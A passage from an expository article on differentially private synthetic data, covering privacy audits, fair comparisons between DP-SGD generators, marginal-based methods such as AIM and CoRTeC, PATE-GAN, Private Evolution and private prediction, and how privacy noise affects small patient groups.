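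An August 2026 study by Modi and colleagues shows how much the proved and measured values can differ. They worked with image classifiers, not generators, and added a filter to DP-SGD. The filter scores records by the largest entries in their gradients and, after each epoch, drops a few of the highest-scoring records from each class. Unlike ordinary outlier removal, this leaves the proved ε unchanged, because a record's score depends only on that record and the current private model, and the number removed is fixed. If two datasets differ in one record and each loses its k highest-scoring records, the remaining datasets still differ in at most one record.

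With the filter, at a guaranteed ε of 10, the measured ε fell from 2.45 to 0.69 for a deliberately mislabelled handwritten digit, and from 3.03 to 0 for a digit altered to fool the classifier. Accuracy in the second test fell by less than one percentage point, although the filter removed about 8% of the training data. Modi and colleagues also designed canaries to get past the filter, and still measured less leakage than without it.

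The paper suggests that either the filtered algorithm is more private than its proof guarantees or current audits miss some leakage. The second possibility should be taken seriously because the filter removes the kind of record that auditors often plant. Once this canary is gone, the attacker has little left to find. The result is much weaker evidence of privacy for an unusual patient whose record scores just below the cut-off and stays in the training data.

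Modi and colleagues' paper also shows why a failed attack does not guarantee privacy. An earlier defence, HAMP, trains a classifier to be less confident and scrambles the confidence scores it reports, which defeats attacks that rely on those scores. A later attack used only the predicted labels, checking whether they were still correct after each image was flipped and shifted slightly. In Modi and colleagues' reproduction, this attack identified 28.5% of the mislabelled training images against HAMP, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It identified 0.95% against their own filter, used without DP, but a future attack may get around that filter too.

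An audit covers one target or set of canaries, one program with particular settings, and the attacks its authors thought of. The error in DPWGAN appeared only at a small ε and a batch size of 1, so most audits would have missed it. An audit's result also depends on its statistical power. An attacker who does no better than chance gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any ε.

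## How do other methods compare with a DP-SGD-trained generator?

Researchers usually compare a new method for private synthetic data with a generator trained with DP-SGD. DP-SGD works on any model that learns from gradients, so a hospital can use it for scans, notes or tables. Only training uses up the privacy budget, and the methods for calculating the privacy loss are mature enough that two teams with the same settings should get nearly the same ε.

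The one-shot guarantee follows from post-processing, so most alternatives to DP-SGD have it too. For example, a method that adds noise to a few hundred counts and builds a synthetic table from the noisy counts incurs privacy loss only once. The main question is therefore which method produces the most useful data for the same privacy loss.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same ε, δ, neighbour relation, privacy unit, public data and number of synthetic records for every method, and tunes each method a similar amount. Published comparisons often fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

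*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) compared several methods on Adult, a public census table used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. All had ε = 2, but δ was 0 for one method, 10⁻⁹ for two others and 10⁻⁵ for the fine-tuned language models. These differences in δ probably matter little. Differences in how methods define neighbouring datasets are easier to overlook. *Privacy without Noisy Gradients* (Greenewald, Yu and colleagues, 2024) scales each record to a length of at most 1 and calls two datasets neighbouring if one record moves by a distance of at most 1. But two records that point in opposite directions can be 2 apart, so replacing one with the other can take two steps, which roughly doubles ε.

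The number of records also affects the scores. In Nnona's tests, a classifier trained on real Adult records had an AUC of 0.840 with 300 records, 0.883 with 1,000 and 0.914 with 4,000. A method can therefore look better just because it was tested with a larger synthetic table.

Testing on public data can distort a comparison most of all. Nnona gave a commercial language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, only the column names of Adult and asked it to write records. This used no private data, so ε was 0. A classifier trained on 1,000 of these records had an AUC of 0.844, slightly above the 0.836 for a language model fine-tuned on the real table at ε = 2. About 70% of Gemini's records were exact copies of the first 25 rows of the public file, which the model had evidently memorised. A hospital's table would not be on the web, so a language model's score on Adult is weak evidence of how well it would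 do there.

### A badly tuned baseline

For several years, comparisons between private GANs were misleading because the methods were not tuned equally. Early GANs trained with DP-SGD performed poorly, and researchers reported large improvements from other private GAN designs. Bie, Kamath and Zhang then found in *Private GANs, Revisited* that the original method had performed poorly mainly because of a bad setting.

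DP-SGD adds noise to the discriminator's updates but not to those of the generator, which learns from the discriminator's feedback. With one discriminator step for each generator step, the discriminator's accuracy at telling real digits from synthetic ones fell to 50%, no better than chance, at the start of training and never recovered. Without privacy, its accuracy was about 60%.

The remedy was to take 50 discriminator steps before each generator step. On the MNIST digits at ε = 10, this raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic images from 40.3% to 93.0% and lowered the FID from 205.3 to 18.5. This change did not increase the privacy loss, because the discriminator still took 450,000 noisy steps in total and only the number of generator steps changed, from 450,000 to 9,000. Lowering the noise instead, with correspondingly fewer steps, gave an accuracy of 57.5% at best.

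Larger batches raised the accuracy to 94.0%. Adjusting the number of discriminator steps during training, based on how well the discriminator recognised synthetic images, raised it to 95.1%. Measuring this reveals nothing new about the private images. The best published result for any other private GAN was 80.9%. At ε = 1, the retuned GAN reached 81.3%, compared with 71.2% for the best of the others.

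The stated ε covers a single training run but not the search for good settings, so a hospital that repeated the search on its own data would have a larger total ε. Still, the result undermines every earlier claim that rested on beating the untuned GAN. Diffusion models trained with DP-SGD, which Dockhorn and colleagues developed independently at the same time, did better than the retuned GAN.

### Noisy counts for tables

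For tables, the strongest alternatives use noisy counts instead of training a neural network. They count how often each combination of values occurs in small groups of columns, such as diagnosis and age band, and add noise to the counts. Each such table of counts is called a marginal. They then fit the distribution that best matches the noisy marginals while assuming as little as possible about everything else, and draw synthetic records from it.

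The methods differ mainly in which marginals they measure. Mahiou and colleagues describe the choices in three common ones:

- **PrivBayes** builds a network in which each column depends on a few others, using a noisy measure of how closely they are related.
- **MST** measures every single column, then enough pairs to link all the columns into a tree without loops, preferring closely related pairs.
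- **AIM** also starts with single columns. It then repeatedly looks for an important group of columns that its current model describes badly, measures that group and refits the model.

Counting uses the privacy budget efficiently because one patient changes only one cell of a marginal, and only by 1. If a hospital with 100,000 patients measures 100 marginals with a total μ of 1, each marginal gets μ = 0.1, and the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 10. For a combination shared by 5,000 patients, that is an error of 0.2%. A neural network would have to learn the same frequency indirectly, from thousands of noisy gradients.

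Strong evidence supports marginal methods on ordinary tables. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark by Tao and colleagues in which private GANs could not accurately reproduce even single-column statistics. A 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Nnona, tested ε values of 0.2, 1 and 5 on five datasets and ranked AIM and a similar method, PrivMRF, highest. It did not include GANs or language models, so it did not test the newest generators trained with DP-SGD.

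Nnona's comparison did include them. The table shows results for 1,000 synthetic records at ε = 2, with 26,048 real records for training. The errors are average differences between the real and synthetic frequencies (total variation distance), and the AUC is for a gradient-boosting classifier tested on real data.

| Method | Single-column error | Error for pairs of columns | Classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
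| Real sample of 1,000 records | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.883 |
| AIM | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.883 |
| MST | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.804 |
| CoRTeC, no language model | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 0.100 | 0.172 | 0.836 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 0.277 | 0.454 | 0.484 |

AIM's synthetic table was almost as good as a real sample of the same size, and both language models were much worse. The Qwen model was trained with a published procedure called DP-LLMTGen, and Nnona warns that this rerun understates how well the procedure performs. But Ponomareva and colleagues report that the developers of the GPT-2 method also found AIM significantly better than their own method. DP-LLMTGen's developers found that its data usually matched the real statistics better than data from several marginal methods, but classifiers trained on its data did better in only 3 of 10 cases. They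 did not compare it with AIM.

Marginal methods have trouble with wide tables. A table with 32 columns has 496 pairs of columns, and one with 1,024 has more than 500,000. Measuring more marginals adds more noise to each, and fitting a model to them takes longer. *Understanding how Differentially Private Generative Models Spend their Privacy Budget* (Ganev, Xu and De Cristofaro, 2023) gave each method an hour to train on 16,000 records. MST could handle 128 columns and PrivBayes 256. A GAN trained with DP-SGD handled 1,024 columns in 24 minutes, because it uses its privacy budget per training step and extra columns enlarge only parts of its networks.

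Patterns that involve many columns are also difficult. Six columns with ten values each have a million possible combinations, so 100,000 patients would leave most cells empty and the noise would hide the rest. Ponomareva and colleagues describe DP-TBART, a transformer trained with DP-SGD that performed worse than AIM on ordinary tables. It performed much better than AIM on two datasets designed around such patterns, one artificial and one made from Wikipedia text. A hospital with 20 columns of admissions data should therefore start with AIM, but one with 1,000 columns of gene measurements may need a neural network.

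### CoRTeC

CoRTeC, which Nnona published in November 2026, also relies on noisy counts, but it fixes the list of counts before looking at any of them. It sorts the records into groups, such as graduates who work 40 hours a week. For each group it publishes the size, the number of people with each outcome and a histogram of every column for each outcome. It also publishes the outcome rate for some combinations of columns. The hospital's staff can read every number in the resulting file before releasing it.

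In Nnona's example, the total budget of ε = 2 consists of 0.04 for the group sizes, 1.568 for the outcome counts and histograms, and 0.392 for the outcome rates. Each patient belongs to only one group, so the number of groups does not increase the privacy loss. The group of graduates has a published size of 762, and each count in its histograms has noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

Anyone can then turn the file into synthetic records, using either the same kind of statistical model as AIM or a language model given the published counts as instructions. In both cases, the program generates more records than it needs and selects a set that closely matches the counts. This is all post-processing, so repeating it later with a better model causes no further privacy loss.

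With the statistical model, classifiers trained on CoRTeC's records came within 0.02 AUC of those trained on a real sample of the same size on three random splits of Adult. The average gap was at most 0.04 on a US health survey and a bank's marketing records. A language model added little, and that small gain depended on recognisable column names. When Nnona replaced the names with neutral codes, most of the language model's scores fell.

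CoRTeC's classifiers do about as well as AIM's, but AIM reproduces pairs of columns more accurately on two of the three datasets because it can adapt its use of the privacy budget to the data. CoRTeC's tests used at most 1,000 synthetic records, and its automatic choice of groups treats the number of records and the list of categories as public. Its main attraction is that a privacy officer can inspect a file of counts far more easily than a network's weights.

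### Teachers that vote

PATE-GAN's generator learns from a student discriminator, which is trained on the noisy votes of many teacher discriminators. Each person's record is used to train only one teacher, so it can affect only that teacher's votes. The privacy guarantee covers the finished generator, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

With this method, the calculated privacy loss can be smaller when the teachers clearly agree. If 95 of 100 teachers agree, changing one vote would almost never change the outcome, so the loss is small. If they split 50 to 50, one patient's data could change the outcome, so the loss is larger. The resulting ε therefore depends on the private data, whereas the hospital can calculate the ε for DP-SGD before training starts.

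The best evidence for PATE-GAN comes from Ganev and colleagues, who found that it consistently did better than their GAN trained with DP-SGD and took 10 minutes rather than 24 on data with 1,024 columns. It also often did better than MST and PrivBayes on complex tasks such as classification. But when researchers later audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, all six leaked more than their stated privacy guarantees allowed. Some of PATE-GAN's earlier success may therefore have come from weaker privacy than the stated ε suggested.

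On images, the retuned DP-SGD GAN did much better than PATE-GAN. At ε = 10, classifiers trained on its digits correctly classified 95.1% of real ones, against 66.7% for PATE-GAN. Two successors to PATE-GAN, G-PATE and DataLens, which drop the student and add noise to the gradients that the teachers send to the generator, reached about 81%. One likely reason for the gap is that each teacher trains on too little data, only 60 digits when 60,000 are split among 1,000 teachers.

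### Fitting a generator to noisy summaries

Another group of methods computes a noisy summary of the private data and then trains a neural network to match it. Training uses only the summary, so the hospital can train for as long as it likes, restart or try another design without increasing ε. But the hospital must also use the summary to judge the results, because testing them against real patient records would use more of the privacy budget.

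DP-MERF turns each record into a long list of random features, averages the lists and adds noise to the average. The generator then learns to produce records whose features have nearly the same average. Because an average over many records needs little noise, the method works almost as well with a small ε as with a large one. In results that *Private GANs, Revisited* collected, its accuracy on MNIST was 82.1% at ε = 10 and 80.7% at ε = 1. It almost equalled the retuned GAN at ε = 1 but was 13 points behind at ε = 10, because a larger privacy budget cannot restore the differences between digits that averaging leaves out.

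Greenewald and colleagues keep more of the data. They choose random directions, compute each patient's position along every direction and add Gaussian noise to each position. The generator learns to produce records whose positions, with the same amount of noise added, have the same distribution. With d columns, m directions and noise of standard deviation σ, the privacy loss is

ε = mα / (2σ²(d − γ)) + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1), where γ = (α² − α)/σ².

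The formula holds for any α above 1 that keeps γ below d, so the publisher can use the α that gives the smallest ε. The d in the first denominator comes from the random choice of directions. A change in one record usually has only a small component along a random direction, so each position reveals only a small part of the change.

The noise is still more than ten times as large as the signal. With 10 columns, 100 directions and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 5.1 requires a σ of about 3.6, while real positions along a random direction typically vary by at most 0.3. The generator can therefore learn only what remains visible after averaging over a great many patients.

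They tested the method at ε = 5.1 on five prediction tasks with Californian census data. On their measure of how well pairs of categories match the real data, where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.35 and 0.64, while a GAN trained with DP-SGD scored between 0.10 and 0.35. But the baseline may again be weak. They adapted the GAN from a public library, and on the income task the classifier trained on its data had an F1 score of 0, meaning it correctly identified no high earners. They also left out methods that need numerical columns cut into bins, so the results do not show whether random projections can compete with AIM.

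### Private Evolution

Private Evolution uses a public image or text model without training it. The hospital needs only to be able to request new images and variations of existing ones, as many commercial services allow. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the public model for a collection of random images.
2. Convert the private and synthetic images into lists of numbers that describe their content.
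3. Let each private image vote for the synthetic image most similar to it.
4. Add noise to the vote counts, and choose synthetic images with probabilities that follow the noisy counts.
5. Ask the model for variations of the chosen images, and return to step 2.

Each private image has one vote per round, so T rounds with noise of standard deviation s give μ = √T/s. With 16 rounds and s = 16, μ is 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The private images never leave the hospital, and the service handles only synthetic ones. To protect patients with several scans, the hospital can scale down each patient's votes so that together they have no more influence than one vote.

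On CIFAR-10, Private Evolution reached an FID below 7.9 at ε = 0.67, where earlier methods based on training had needed an ε of about 32. It also produced large, detailed images from a private set of only 100 cat photographs, far too few for DP-SGD. But both datasets contain everyday photographs, which the public models already generate well. On Camelyon17, a large set of tissue images, classifiers trained on Private Evolution's images were 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.6, compared with 91.1% at ε = 10 for those trained on images from a model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The small difference in ε is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 11 points. Private Evolution can only select from images the public model can already generate, whereas fine-tuning can make the model generate new kinds of images.

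The hospital can request further variations after the last round without more privacy loss, but Ponomareva and colleagues recommend the method for synthetic collections no larger than the private one. Nnona notes that attempts to use it on tables with a language model have not improved on simple baselines.

### Paying for every token

Private prediction leaves the model unprotected and adds noise to its output. To write a synthetic clinical note, the hospital could give a public language model 100 prompts, each with a different real note and a request for a similar one. A program combines the 100 predictions for the next token, using noise or random sampling so that no single note has much influence on the token chosen. It adds that token to all the prompts and repeats the process for the next one. The hospital avoids the expense of DP-SGD training, but every token adds to the privacy loss.

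If each output has μ = 0.1 and draws on the same patients, N outputs have a total μ of 0.1 × √N. For 100 outputs, the total is μ = 1, the same as for one training run with μ = 1, and ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For 10,000 outputs, μ is 10 and ε is about 92, while the trained generator's ε stays at about 4.4 however much it produces. Training therefore gives less privacy loss beyond 100 outputs.

If each output is a single token, the break-even point comes before the end of the first note. A 300-token note would have μ = 1.7. To write 1,000 such notes with a total μ of 1, the hospital could allow each token only μ = 0.0018, so the text would reflect almost nothing of the private data.

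Newer methods reduce the privacy loss by using each patient's record for only one synthetic note. With 100,000 real notes from different patients, the hospital could form 1,000 groups of 100 and write one synthetic note from each group. Alice's record then affects 300 tokens instead of 300,000, so each token can have μ = 0.058. A second set of 1,000 notes would raise the total μ from 1 to 1.4. Other methods first predict the next token with a public model and use privacy budget only if the private prediction differs, since a phrase such as "blood pressure" reveals nothing about a patient.

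These changes have increased the output from about a dozen examples to thousands, enough to train a small classifier or give another model examples to imitate. But Ponomareva and colleagues report that the texts, taken together, often represent the private collection poorly.

### Which method leads?

The best method depends on the type and amount of data and on how small ε has to be. The table combines the December 2025 recommendations of Ponomareva and colleagues with the other results above.

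| Data | Amount and budget | Leading method |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Thousands of records, up to a few dozen columns, ε from 0.2 to 5 | AIM and similar marginal methods |
| Images | More than 10,000, ε around 10 | Pretrained diffusion model, fine-tuned with DP-SGD |
| Images | Fewer than 5,000, or ε below 1 | Private Evolution |
| Text | Tens of thousands of texts, ε of 1 or more | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned with DP-SGD |

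The first row has the best support, because AIM has outperformed other methods in tests by several independent groups. CoRTeC now roughly matches it for training classifiers at ε = 2. Mahiou and colleagues found that AIM outperformed MST on a small wine dataset only when ε was above 0.5, so MST, the simpler method, may be enough for a very strict privacy budget.

The limits for images are rules of thumb. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, fine-tuned diffusion models still worked well on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, with tens of thousands of images that resembled the public images. A newer approach captions each private image, makes the captions differentially private and generates new images from them. Ponomareva and colleagues consider it promising where sharp, detailed pictures matter most, but some images, such as screenshots, are hard to describe.

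For text, fine-tuning gives the best quality if the hospital has enough notes and computing power. Hu and colleagues showed on 28,846 abstracts that fine-tuning can work at ε = 1. With only a few hundred notes, the hospital would have to use Private Evolution or private prediction.

### What happens to small groups

Privacy noise harms small groups most, whichever method the hospital uses. The noise in a count is as large for a group of 150 patients as for one of 15,000, so its relative effect is 100 times as large for the smaller group. In CoRTeC's Adult release at ε = 2, the outcome rate has an error of about 10 percentage points for a group of 150, and the error would be about 1 point for a group of 1,500. For the group of 150, the error doubles to 20 points at ε = 1 and reaches 40 at ε = 0.5, which makes the rate useless.

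CoRTeC does not publish rates for combinations whose noisy count is below 150. Nnona can reduce the errors by forming larger groups, and its automatic version uses three groups of at least 4,434 people instead of twelve groups, the smallest of which has 380. This improves the average scores, but someone may need separate outcome rates for the smaller groups that were merged.

DP-SGD has the same weakness, because it learns patterns that many patients share more readily than rare ones. With a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 4. If six patients with a rare disease each push the model by 0.1 in the same direction, their total push is 0.6, which the noise hides. Repeating the step many times helps somewhat, but a model with a small ε may never learn what distinguishes these patients. In Private Evolution, a synthetic scan that resembles only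 those six patients gets six votes, which noise with a standard deviation of 16 can easily cancel.

Average scores can hide the loss of a whole group. Nnona tried a version of CoRTeC that generated records separately for each published combination. This version produced no records for groups that the published combinations did not cover, yet the synthetic table passed every overall check. The same checks would also miss a group lost because of noise, although noise did not cause this loss.

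Chung and colleagues found that classifiers trained on synthetic images from advanced diffusion models sometimes did better for underrepresented groups than classifiers trained directly on real images with DP-SGD. However, they judged privacy by membership inference and included generators without a DP guarantee, so their result does not show that a differentially private generator would also do better for these groups.

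A hospital should therefore check accuracy separately for each group that matters to its users. These checks use the real records again, so they need their own noise, and for the smallest groups that noise may be too large for the hospital to tell whether the synthetic data are accurate.
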